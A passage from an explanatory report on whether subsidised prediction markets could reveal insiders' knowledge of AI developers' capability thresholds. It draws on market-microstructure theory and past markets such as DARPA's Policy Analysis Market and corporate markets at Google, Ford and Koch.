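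Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers are asked to assess the company's reasoning and say where they disagree, but not to rule directly on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A market could use such a ruling if the reviewer agreed in advance to give one, and to include a probability if the evidence was unclear. The reviewer would also need to be free to publish it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work for METR. Anthropic did neither, but a trader could not have known that beforehand. For its November assessment, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

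Official records have a clear date and wording, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a securities filing. Anthropic declared its threshold met in a filing of 10 November, but two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A question that accepted the filing would have settled "yes", while one that relied on those pages would still have stood at "no". The filing gave the date of the company's decision, not the date the threshold was crossed.

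Records held by AI regulators could also settle such a question, if the law requires developers to report and the regulator publishes the reports. A regulator's finding that a company had broken its own safety framework would be less useful. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers for this, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

The last option is to wait until the developer can safely publish the evidence. This suits questions where secrecy matters for only a year or two, but it ties up traders' money. At an interest rate of 4%, $1 paid in two years is worth about 92 cents today. Unless the platform pays interest, a contract certain to resolve "yes" would trade at around 92 cents, and readers would wrongly infer an 8% chance of "no". The developer might also never publish the evidence.

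### Who decides a disputed outcome

Even a carefully written rule needs someone to apply it. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction platforms, has relied on a separate system called UMA to do this. In early 2025, anyone could propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and others then had a short period to challenge it. If challenges continued, holders of UMA's digital token voted on the answer. Votes counted in proportion to the tokens staked, and voters could have money in the market they were judging.

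In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Traders challenged the proposed "yes", and the token holders eventually settled the market as "no". Trading exceeded $200 million. The photographs were public, so the dispute was only about what "suit" meant.

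A dispute over whether faster progress was "substantially attributable" to automation would be harder to settle, because the voters could not see most of the evidence. A panel with access to the evidence and no money at stake would be a better judge. Its members would be hard to find, because most people who have seen such evidence work for the developer or have promised to keep its information confidential.

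## How does a prediction market draw out what a few people know?

Once a question has a settlement rule and someone to apply it, people can bet on the answer. Suppose a contract trading at 10 cents pays $1 if a developer announces by 30 June that it has met its threshold for automated AI research. The price implies a 10% chance, but an engineer at the company who has seen the latest test results puts it at 90%. The engineer expects to profit at any price below 90 cents and starts to buy.

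On most large exchanges, traders post offers to buy or sell at prices they choose. Suppose others are offering to sell 500 contracts at 11 cents, 500 at 20 cents and 1,000 at 40 cents. The engineer takes the cheapest first and pays $555 for all 2,000. The latest price is now 40 cents, four times the old one, although the engineer has told no one anything. Some onlookers will guess that a well-informed person is buying and will raise their own bids. If the announcement comes, the engineer makes $1,445.

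A market does not need many such traders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that credited about 3% of them with most of the price movement towards the right answer.

But the engineer could buy only because 2,000 contracts were for sale. When only insiders can answer a question, people have good reason not to offer any contracts, because whoever sells to an insider should expect to lose money.

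### Why there may be no trade

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a formal version of this worry. They assumed that traders have already met their needs for insurance and investment, so their only remaining reason to trade is to win a bet. They also assumed that traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret any piece of evidence, and are all rational and know this about one another. They proved that under those conditions new private information never leads to a trade, because one side's willingness to bet is evidence that the bet is bad for the other side.

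In their example, two people, here called Ana and Ben, consider a $1 bet on a yes-or-no event. The evidence can be in any of five states, in which the chance of "yes" is 80%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 20%. Ana cannot tell state 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Ben cannot tell state 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the true state is 3. Ana knows only that it is 3 or 4, and calculates a two-thirds chance of "yes". Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, and calculates a two-thirds chance of "no". If neither reasons any further, they bet against each other.

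Suppose each of them now considers what the other must know. In state 1 Ben knows the state and would refuse to bet on "no". If Ana sees "1 or 2" and Ben is still willing to bet, the state must be 2, where "yes" is unlikely, so Ana should refuse. In state 5 Ana would refuse, so by the same reasoning Ben should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". That leaves only state 3, where the bet is an even gamble. Two people who dislike risk even slightly will both decline it, so no trade reveals the useful information they both had.

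Real traders often break these assumptions. Some bet for fun, some overrate their own judgement and some want insurance. Many of these people bet on elections and football matches, but very few bet on the wording of one company's capability threshold. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they have no information about it. An ordinary market cannot obtain that person's information. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock) adds that in a thin market, with very few traders or very little money, an informed person should not even post an offer. A public bid of 60 cents would reveal much of what the engineer knows, with little chance that anyone would accept it.

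Grossman and Stiglitz describe a related paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices reflected everything anyone knew, nobody could profit from finding things out, so nobody would pay to do it. But prices would then reflect nothing, and someone could profit by investigating. In the only stable outcome of their model, prices reveal part of what informed traders know, and random changes in supply hide the rest, which leaves those traders enough profit to cover their costs. An AI developer's staff learn the answer at work, so they don't have to pay for it. But trading on it is risky, so the price has to stay wrong by enough to reward whoever takes that risk.

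### What happens when someone always offers to trade

A market maker is a person or formula that always offers to buy and sell, so a trader does not have to find someone to trade with. It buys at one price, the bid, and sells at a higher one, the ask. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that a gap between the two, called the spread, appears even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit. The market maker loses money to insiders and needs the spread to recover it from everyone else.

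Suppose 2,000 trades are spread over many contracts like the one with a 10% chance. Insiders, who know the answers, make 5% of the trades, and other traders buy or sell at random. Of the 100 insiders, 10 know that the event will happen and buy, while 90 know that it will not and sell. The other 1,900 traders split into 950 buyers and 950 sellers, and the event happens for 95 in each group. In total, the event happens for 105 of the 960 buyers, or 10.9%, so the market maker breaks even with an ask of 10.9 cents. It happens for 95 of the 1,040 sellers, or 9.1%, so the break-even bid is 9.1 cents.

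If half of the traders are insiders, there are 600 buyers, and the event happens for 150 of them, so the ask has to rise to 25 cents. The same calculation for sellers puts the bid at 3.6 cents.

| Insiders' share of traders | Opening bid | Opening ask | Average number of trades before the market maker's estimate reaches 90%, if the event will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 cents | 10.9 cents | 880 |
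| 20% | 6.9 cents | 14.3 cents | 55 |
| 50% | 3.6 cents | 25 cents | 8 |

The market maker revises its estimate after every trade. When insiders are rare, a purchase is weak evidence and moves the estimate only from 10% to 10.9%. When half the traders are insiders, one purchase moves it to 25%. With few insiders, prices are therefore fair but the market maker learns slowly, and a specialist question about one company might never attract 880 trades.

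These figures are optimistic about the market, because the example assumes that ordinary traders accept any price. Glosten and Milgrom also considered traders who care what they pay. If each ordinary trader's valuation of the contract is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 20 cents, their formula implies that the market maker can't break even at any ask once insiders exceed about 13% of traders. Each time the market maker raises the ask, some ordinary buyers leave, so insiders make up a larger share of those who remain and the ask has to rise again. Once trading stops, nobody can learn from it, and the market stays shut until the insiders leave or the news gets out another way.

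Glosten and Milgrom noted that everyone could be better off if the market maker took losses on some trades and recovered them on others. On a question that only insiders can answer, there may be too few ordinary traders to recover the losses from, and then somebody has to pay for them.

### Hanson's subsidised market maker

The standard remedy is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which uses a formula to set prices and a sponsor's money to trade. It builds on scoring rules like the Brier score. A logarithmic scoring rule pays a forecaster *b* × ln(*r*), plus a constant, where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and *b* is a sum of money the sponsor chooses. In Hanson's version, anyone can replace the current estimate with their own and receive the new score minus the old one. Somebody who raises the estimate from 10% to 90% gains *b* × ln(0.9/0.1)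 if the event happens and loses the same amount if it does not.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a system in which anyone who disagrees with the current estimate can expect to profit by changing it, without finding another person to bet against. The system works like an ordinary scoring rule when there is one participant and like a market when there are many, though the sponsor still pays only for the overall improvement from the first estimate to the last.

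Chen and Pennock describe a version that is easier to run, in which traders buy "yes" and "no" shares that pay $1 each if they turn out to be right. If traders hold *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, the cost function is

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* × ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the difference between the value of *C* after the trade and its value before. The price of a "yes" share is

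*p* = exp(*y*/*b*) / (exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

and it rises with every "yes" share sold. The sponsor sets the starting price by choosing the starting values of *y* and *n*. From these formulas, raising the price from *p* to *r* costs *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

Suppose that *b*, the liquidity parameter, is $10,000 and the price starts at 10%. The engineer buys about 43,940 shares, at an average of 50 cents each, until the price reaches 90%. This costs 10,000 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about $21,970. If the announcement comes, the shares pay $43,940, a profit of about $21,970. If it does not, the engineer loses the whole stake. An engineer whose true belief is 90% expects to make about $17,580, and stops there because the next share would cost more than it seems to be worth.

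If the market opens at 10%, the sponsor can lose at most 10,000 × ln(1/0.1), or about $23,030, if the event happens, and only about $1,050 if it does not. If 10% is a fair estimate, the sponsor's expected loss is at most about $3,250. Because the sponsor adds money, traders as a group can gain, so the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem no longer applies.

In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets using Hanson's rule were more accurate than markets in which each trade required one trader to accept another's offer. The experiment involved large groups, so it is weak evidence about a lone insider.

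### Would the money tempt an insider?

An experienced engineer at a leading AI company might earn $500,000 a year in salary and shares, so a profit of $21,970 is about 16 days' pay. To make that profit, the engineer has to stake the same amount and risk losing their job and unvested shares, and perhaps facing a court case. If getting caught would cost $1 million, a 2.2% chance of it cancels out the profit even for someone certain of the answer.

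A sponsor can raise the reward by raising *b*. With *b* at $100,000, moving the price from 10% to 90% earns about $219,700, but the engineer needs the same amount to do it. Someone with only $1,000 could move the price from 10% to 18.6% in the smaller market, but only to 10.9% in the larger one. A larger subsidy therefore suits insiders with plenty of money, and may make the price less informative if those willing to trade have little.

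The people with the least to lose are the most likely to take the risk. They might include contractors, staff who are about to leave, and friends who have heard something second-hand. Many of them will know less than the engineer does.

### Delay and bluffing

An insider who alone knows the answer has a reason to trade slowly. In a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, a single informed trader splits a large purchase into small ones and hides them among the trades of people with other motives. The price moves gradually towards the truth and reaches it only as trading ends. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) found strong evidence that real prediction markets fit Kyle's model. This delay is a serious drawback for a government that wants several months' warning of a dangerous AI model.

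Competition between insiders shortens the delay before the market price reflects what they know. If many of the employees who see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report could trade on it, each would want to buy before the others did. When only two or three people know a result, they have less reason to hurry and could even agree to wait.

Hanson's rule does not remove the problem. Chen and Pennock note that it rewards honesty only "myopically", meaning honesty is best for someone who ignores the effect on later trades. Suppose the engineer expects a "yes" but first pushes the price down from 10% to 5%. Other traders take this as bad news and push it down to 3%. The engineer then buys all the way up to 90%. With *b* at $10,000, the profit if the event happens is about $27,080, which is $5,110 more than from honest trading. If nobody reacts to the bluff, the engineer can reverse it at no cost beyond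 any fees. The main danger is that another informed trader corrects the price first, leaving the engineer with a loss on the bluff.

### Can manipulators mislead the public?

Some people would willingly lose money in a market to change what the public believes. For instance, a developer about to sell shares might want a low price on a question about dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the market with *b* at $10,000 stands at 50%, and someone acting for the developer pushes it down to 10%. If the event happens, the manipulator loses about $16,090. An insider would have made $5,880 by moving the price from 50% to 90%, but now makes $21,970 by moving it from 10% to 90%. The extra $16,090 comes entirely from the manipulator.

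*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market with a manipulator. If other traders do not know what price the manipulator wants, the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about that target can make prices more accurate, because it increases the profits from informed trading. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* argues that a market open to almost anyone should become more accurate as the number of wealthy interests known to want to manipulate it grows. An earlier laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus for high prices. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were no less accurate.

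The argument depends on informed traders who are willing and able to bet against the manipulator. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tested it under harsher conditions. Traders received private hints that were right two-thirds of the time, while onlookers used the market to forecast the answer. The manipulators knew the truth, had plenty of money and earned more when the onlookers' bets were further from the truth. They destroyed the market's usefulness and misled the onlookers. The design deliberately favoured the manipulators, and each version of the experiment had only one session. Outstanding offers to buy and sell stayed informative after the trades had become misleading, which is a reason for a platform to publish all open offers along with the latest price.

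*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on 817 real markets on the website Manifold. The researchers randomly pushed each market's price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. Later traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more activity and an outside source of probability estimates. A market on a developer's secret test results would usually have few traders, little activity and no outside estimate. However, the pushes were small enough to leave prices believable, and traders might have responded more strongly to a sudden jump to 90%.

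Hanson and Oprea's argument is therefore weakest on questions that only insiders can answer. Employment contracts and laws stop insiders from trading, and insiders are the people who could profit by correcting a false price.

### Traders who can influence the outcome

Other traders can change the event they have bet on, so they don't need to mislead anyone. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes. The contract depended on the price at a single moment, so a trader could tip the result by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last ten seconds. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a large burst of Bitcoin trading ran against it. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Together,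 these accounts made $8.2 million in about two months, mostly at the expense of small traders.

In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and soon it was averaging over the final 60 seconds. Dai and colleagues had flagged accounts for manipulation over the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $7.4 million from manipulation in that period and only $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

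A contract on a developer's announcement has a similar weakness, because an executive who can move the announcement from 30 June to 1 July can decide the outcome. A sponsor could open contracts with several deadlines, so that a short delay would change the outcome of only one.

Interference with the model or its tests would be worse. Someone who bet "yes" would gain if the model became more dangerous, and someone who bet "no" would gain from a weak test or an unreported score. A subsidy large enough to attract insiders also increases their reward for tampering. The platform could ban the people who run the tests or approve the announcements, but they often know the most.

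### Proposals for subsidised AI markets

The case for a subsidy is that the sponsor pays mainly for useful information. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor loses money only if the final price is closer to the truth than the starting price, and makes money if traders move the price the wrong way. If the sponsor's starting estimates of 10% were fair, 100 markets with *b* at $10,000 would be expected to cost at most about $325,000 in total.

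A recent essay, *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, calls on AI developers, large technology companies and philanthropists to pay for markets on jobs, wages and AI capabilities. It argues that existing questions are too coarse to guide decisions, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June. A funder could provide money for both sides of a contract and accept the trading risk, but the essay recommends sponsorship instead. Under sponsorship, the funder pays traders who make the market easier to use, for example by posting offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Polymarket already offers sponsorship of this kind. The essay leaves open how much money it would take to get good estimates.

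On insider-only questions, sponsorship of this kind pays the people who stand to lose the most to insiders. Someone who always bought and sold the 10% contract at 10 cents would lose 90 cents per contract to a fully informed insider when the event happened and 10 cents when it did not, an average of 18 cents. The sponsor's payments would have to cover that loss, and nobody knows in advance how many insiders will trade. With Hanson's market maker, the sponsor knows in advance the most it could lose.

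The essay also sets conditions for a good contract that many insider-only questions don't meet: an outcome that anyone can check, a stable data source, protection against gaming and enough public interest to attract traders. It specifically warns against relying on a single company's voluntary disclosures, which are how most capability thresholds come to light. Official employment figures meet the conditions much better.

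AI developers would also be awkward sponsors for questions about themselves, because a developer that subsidised a market on its own unreleased models would be paying its staff to reveal its secrets. Donors or governments would be more natural sponsors, but they could not release the developer's staff from their confidentiality agreements.

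## How have earlier markets on closely held information performed?

The US government nearly sponsored a public prediction market on sensitive questions in 2003, but politicians stopped it before anyone could trade. Other markets opened but gave wrong forecasts, some because too few people traded and some because nobody who knew the answer took part. These are separate problems. A subsidy can attract more traders, but it does little to overcome opposition in the Senate or to free insiders from an oath of secrecy.

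### The Policy Analysis Market

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for speculative research, sponsored the project in 2003. Hanson, who helped design it, gives its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The market was to cover eight countries, which Reason magazine listed as Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would have predicted military activity, political instability, economic growth and the extent of US military and financial involvement. Other contracts would have covered world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism.

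The designers cared most about combinations of events, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect that country's stability, its neighbours and the price of oil. There were so many possible combinations that each had very few traders. In an early trial, a dozen students traded with real money for a few days and made only about a dozen trades. The team then tested an automated market maker in the laboratory, where six traders at a time had to set 255 prices in five minutes. The market maker gave more accurate prices than the other methods.

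The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidize the market maker, or about $500 for each of roughly a hundred basic markets, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. An official who knew of a planned coup would hardly have risked prison for such a small bet, so the prices would probably have reflected outsiders' opinions. The team had considered running the market inside the government, where some people hold secret information, but it met legal obstacles and found no agency keen to take part.

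On 28 July 2003, two senators publicly described the project as a government plan to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. Hanson calls this false, and *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives much tamer examples of possible contracts, such as one on how fast Egypt's non-oil output would grow. But a sample screen in the background of the project's website mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack from North Korea. In May, DARPA itself had used the example of a biological attack on Israel to explain the wider research programme to Congress.

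Press reports also made the market sound larger and closer to opening than it was. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) gave a launch date of 1 August, and Reason reported plans for 10,000 traders by October at a cost of $8 million. According to Hanson, registration was to open on 1 August for 100 testers, each given $100 by the project. Public trading was to start in January 2004, and a DARPA official had requested the $8 million but never received it.

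The secretary of defense cancelled the programme on 29 July, one day after the senators spoke. Hanson writes that in that time nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusation was correct or whether they could drop the offending parts. The project was already vulnerable because the Senate had voted to end all funding for the office that ran it, over privacy concerns about another of the office's projects.

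Nobody had traded before the market was cancelled, so the case provides no evidence about accuracy. It does show that a good design does little to protect a market whose contracts sound ghoulish. A contract that pays out if an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon would be open to the same criticism.

### Secrets that stayed out of the price

In 2003 the betting exchange TradeSports offered contracts on whether weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq. Traders thought it very likely, but the stockpiles did not exist. *Irak WMDs prediction markets* quotes Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who thought it unsurprising that poor public information had misled the market along with everyone else. In a later paper with Erik Snowberg, they argued that the market had no information to combine. An Iraqi with friends in the government might have heard something useful, but such a person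 was unlikely to be trading.

Hanson objected to this reasoning in the blog post *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*. He disputed that there was ever "no" information, and described such misses as a failure of markets "to mooch stuff for free". A sponsor could have paid for better information. But the best-informed people were Iraqi officials and weapons scientists, and a subsidy seems unlikely to have persuaded them to open accounts with a foreign bookmaker during a war.

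A second well-known miss came on 19 July 2005, when President George W. Bush nominated John Roberts to the Supreme Court. The blog post *Trading in Roberts Futures at Tradesports* (2005) reconstructed that evening's trading from the exchange's data.

| Time (US Eastern) | Price of a $1 contract on Roberts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 5:55 pm | 1 cent | Outsider |
| 6:34 pm | 10 cents | One of several contenders |
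| 6:48 pm | 30 cents | Close behind Edith Jones, at about 36 cents |
| 7:00 pm | 42 cents | Favourite, but only briefly |
| 7:40 pm | 25 cents | Favourite for good |
| 7:46 pm | Jumps from 60 to 90 cents | News agency names Roberts |

The market forecast this badly. Traders gave Roberts a 1% chance less than two hours before the news and only a one-in-four chance six minutes before it. Yet the price rose thirtyfold in the hour before 7 pm, which suggests that some information was getting out. The data do not show whether the buyers had heard from the White House, had spoken to reporters or had worked out that other candidates had been ruled out.

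*The Magic of Markets* (Farrell, 2005) describes an argument between two law professors that followed the miss. Orin Kerr thought that TradeSports prices merely echoed a handful of newspapers and blogs. Jim Lindgren replied that markets should on balance beat experts, or at least experts without first-hand knowledge of the decision. Neither claimed that the price would reveal a choice known only to the president's circle.

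The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that prediction markets are often accurate because they give people strong incentives to reveal what they know and because they combine widely dispersed information. His account fits both misses. Knowledge of Iraq's weapons and of Bush's choice was concentrated in a few people who had strong reasons to keep quiet, so traders could combine only what others knew.

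Twenty years later, markets had far more money in them, but their accuracy still depended on whether inside information could leak. Before the papal conclave of May 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet tens of millions of dollars on the next pope. They gave Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV, a chance of about 1%. Nobody knew the answer until the last ballot, so there was nothing to leak before then. For about an hour after the white smoke appeared, the 133 voting cardinals knew the result but were shut inside the Vatican without their phones. During that hour, traders pushed up the price of bets on Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the favourite.

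The Norwegian Nobel Committee chose the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado for the 2025 Peace Prize several days before the October announcement. On the evening before the announcement, Polymarket traders gave her a less than 4% chance of winning. Overnight the price rose above 70%, and the Norwegian Nobel Institute began to investigate a possible leak. The jump alone cannot show whether a person talked or somebody found the name on a computer system. In either case, the market gave the public only a few hours' warning of the decision.

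### Markets inside companies

A company can invite its own staff to bet, so nobody has to break a confidence to take part. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest such markets. Their draft names one firm as Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. The published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), calls it "Firm X". Both researchers had ties to the companies. For example, Cowgill helped start Google's market, and Zitzewitz was a visiting scientist at Google for part of 2008.

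| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company targets, such as user numbers and launch dates | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic data, commodity prices, politics |
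| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for a few $100 gift certificates | Published ranking, no money |
| Market's error compared with in-house forecast | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The last row uses the mean squared error, the average of the squared forecasting errors, which is similar to the Brier score for probabilities. Ford's market was compared with the strongest alternative, a specialist's official sales forecasts, which the company used to plan production. The comparison covers only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The Google and Koch results are statistically much firmer, but those markets were compared with weaker forecasts. Before each market opened, an expert divided the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely, and the researchers calculated a forecast from the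 boundaries. The experts may have put less effort into this than Ford's specialist put into a sales forecast.

Google's staff were too optimistic about their own company, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that a project priced at a 70% chance of finishing on time had a true chance of only about 40%. Prices on good outcomes were also 3 to 4 points higher after a 2% rise in Google's shares, which is hard to explain except by mood. The optimism faded over the two and a half years, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones left.

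Ford's market on new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, did worst. Traders bet on whether each feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group, and they badly overrated those with only lukewarm support among staff. The data cover just 15 days, so they can't show whether these traders would also have improved. Koch's market had almost no bias from the start, even with only 57 traders, but its questions covered topics like unemployment and oil prices, on which Koch's staff had no inside information.

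In Google's markets, members of a project's team and their friends made 10% of the trades. They were more likely than others to bet on good news about the project, and they made no systematic profit from what they knew. Experienced software engineers at headquarters, a broader group with fewer reasons to be loyal to any one project, were less optimistic and made more profit. If AI developers are similar, the people who build a model may predict its launch date less accurately than knowledgeable colleagues outside the team.

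Even Google, which shared a great deal with its staff, kept its most closely held information out of its prediction market. The market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly targets, but some projects were too secret for a market open to everyone. Google also ran no markets on the targets that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A good forecast of those targets could have counted as inside information, so Google might have had to restrict its employees' share trading or publish bad news early. Company markets therefore have a good record mainly on matters that many colleagues could already see.

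### Why companies closed them

All three companies later dropped these markets, although most of the forecasts had been good. At Google, one market had repeatedly given the company little chance of hiring a senior executive on schedule. After missing the target for six quarters in a row, managers changed their plans and made the hire the following quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it predicted problems with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that they believe most readers would have heard of.

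They suggest that executives may prefer a vague measure of a project that is going badly. Executives may also already know about the trouble and not want the whole workforce to find out, or may think that optimistic employees work harder. All these motives would be at least as strong at an AI developer whose market predicted that its next model would be dangerous.

Google's first market closed in 2011 for another reason. Schwarz explains in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that its creators had always meant it to become a public product. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the United States, so Google, Microsoft and Yahoo jointly asked a federal regulator to permit prediction markets. But after the 2008 financial crisis, politicians lost interest in loosening financial rules. The project could not get enough engineers for a public launch, and most of the team moved on.

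Schwarz started a second market at Google in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed a bet by late 2022, but it was hard to find managers who would use it. Those who forecast Google's need for computers, power and land mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate, but they cared more about being able to explain and adjust their figures. A vice-president at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, told Schwarz that forecasts of safety measures would help divisions share information, but that his own division was trying to restrict that sharing.

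In 2022 Google's second market held a contest on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's management much more than the staff who worked on such models. The contest's questions were mainly about Google's own progress, such as whether it would add a language model to Gmail by spring 2023. Schwarz concluded that executives would have preferred forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI. Those forecasts are also easier to collect, because no manager at Google has to share data or take the blame. But Google's staff are outsiders on OpenAI's plans, so a market focused on competitors would collect less private information.

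In 2024 an Anthropic employee announced that the company had also launched an internal market, with a "focus on decision-makers". Such a market might well draw on what the testers know, but its prices would inform the company's managers and not the public.

### The intelligence agencies' market

US intelligence agencies went further than any company in letting people with secret information trade. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network. In earlier comparisons, access to secrets gave its traders no visible advantage over the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime, or roughly 44 each. Participants traded in points because real money could have created conflicts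 of interest.

Samotin and colleagues write that these forecasts were more accurate than the agencies' traditional reports. The evidence is weak because the reports rarely gave probabilities, so in the main comparison five analysts had to estimate what probability each report implied. Their estimates closely followed their own opinions, and their personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

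The market's main problem was that hardly anyone used its results. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it over the years it ran. No agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to the research office that had helped create it. That office considered routine operation outside its job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

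Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals what had gone wrong with the market. Sixty per cent cited bureaucratic politics, such as experts' fears for their status. Fifty-six per cent said that analysts and policymakers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% said that people did not know how accurate the market was. Only 8% said the market was hard to use or its methods hard to understand. The researchers found most of the participants through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, so the sample may leave out committed opponents of the market.

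Better forecasters might not have solved the problem of secrets either. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the volunteers' project, admits in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that forecasts add little when little public information is available, as when politicians base a decision on classified data.

### What people bet on now

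Traders on two of today's public platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, exchange billions of dollars a month. But an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% of Polymarket's. Its writer, who created Google's second market and now runs an AI forecasting company, sorted about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and judged that only 6,797 could be useful to anyone besides the traders.

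Growth in betting helped these useful markets at first. Their volume rose steeply from 2023 and peaked at $534 million a month around the US election of November 2024, and their accuracy improved until early 2025. Neither volume nor accuracy has risen since. By early 2026, volume was about $466 million a month, and a typical useful market attracted $42,000, about half as much as at the peak. Most of the money went to a few famous questions, such as whether the US government would shut down, which attracted $288 million.

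Higher trading volume does not reliably make a market more accurate. In Asterisk's analysis, markets with higher volume were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days, which about a quarter of them did. In shorter markets, volume made no clear difference. The economist Paul Tetlock had earlier found something similar in one-day TradeSports contracts on sport and finance, where greater liquidity never brought prices closer to the outcome and sometimes moved them further away. One possible reason is that the most popular questions attract people who bet for fun faster than they attract informed traders.

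Prediction markets do best on dangers that are already in the news. Asterisk magazine counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in total trading volume. In one week of June 2025, traders put the chance of a US strike on Iran at 58% while many Middle East experts dismissed the possibility, and US bombers set out soon afterwards. But the magazine found no news story that had begun with a prediction market, because a subject has to be prominent before enough people will bet on it. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 attracted only about $8,000 each. Just before the Omicron variant arrived, traders in one of them put the chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of 2021 at 3%, and cases did exceed that number.

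Prediction markets cover unreleased AI models even less than they cover viruses. The magazine Asterisk found a few dozen markets about AI, with $25 million traded on which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi runs a weekly version, which it settles using Arena, a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. Asterisk doubts that these prices would tell someone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation much. The markets also do not cover what a model can do before its release.

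## What happened when insiders bet on AI companies, and what does the law now allow?

Some employees of AI companies have bet on what they learned at work. OpenAI has confirmed one case, US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer over another, and analysts suspect dozens more. So far, the known bets on AI could have given the public at most a few days' warning of a product launch.

### Bets on OpenAI

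Polymarket's international platform records trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can search. Each account appears as a "wallet" identified by a string of characters instead of a name, so outsiders can see what a wallet bet and when, but not who owns it.

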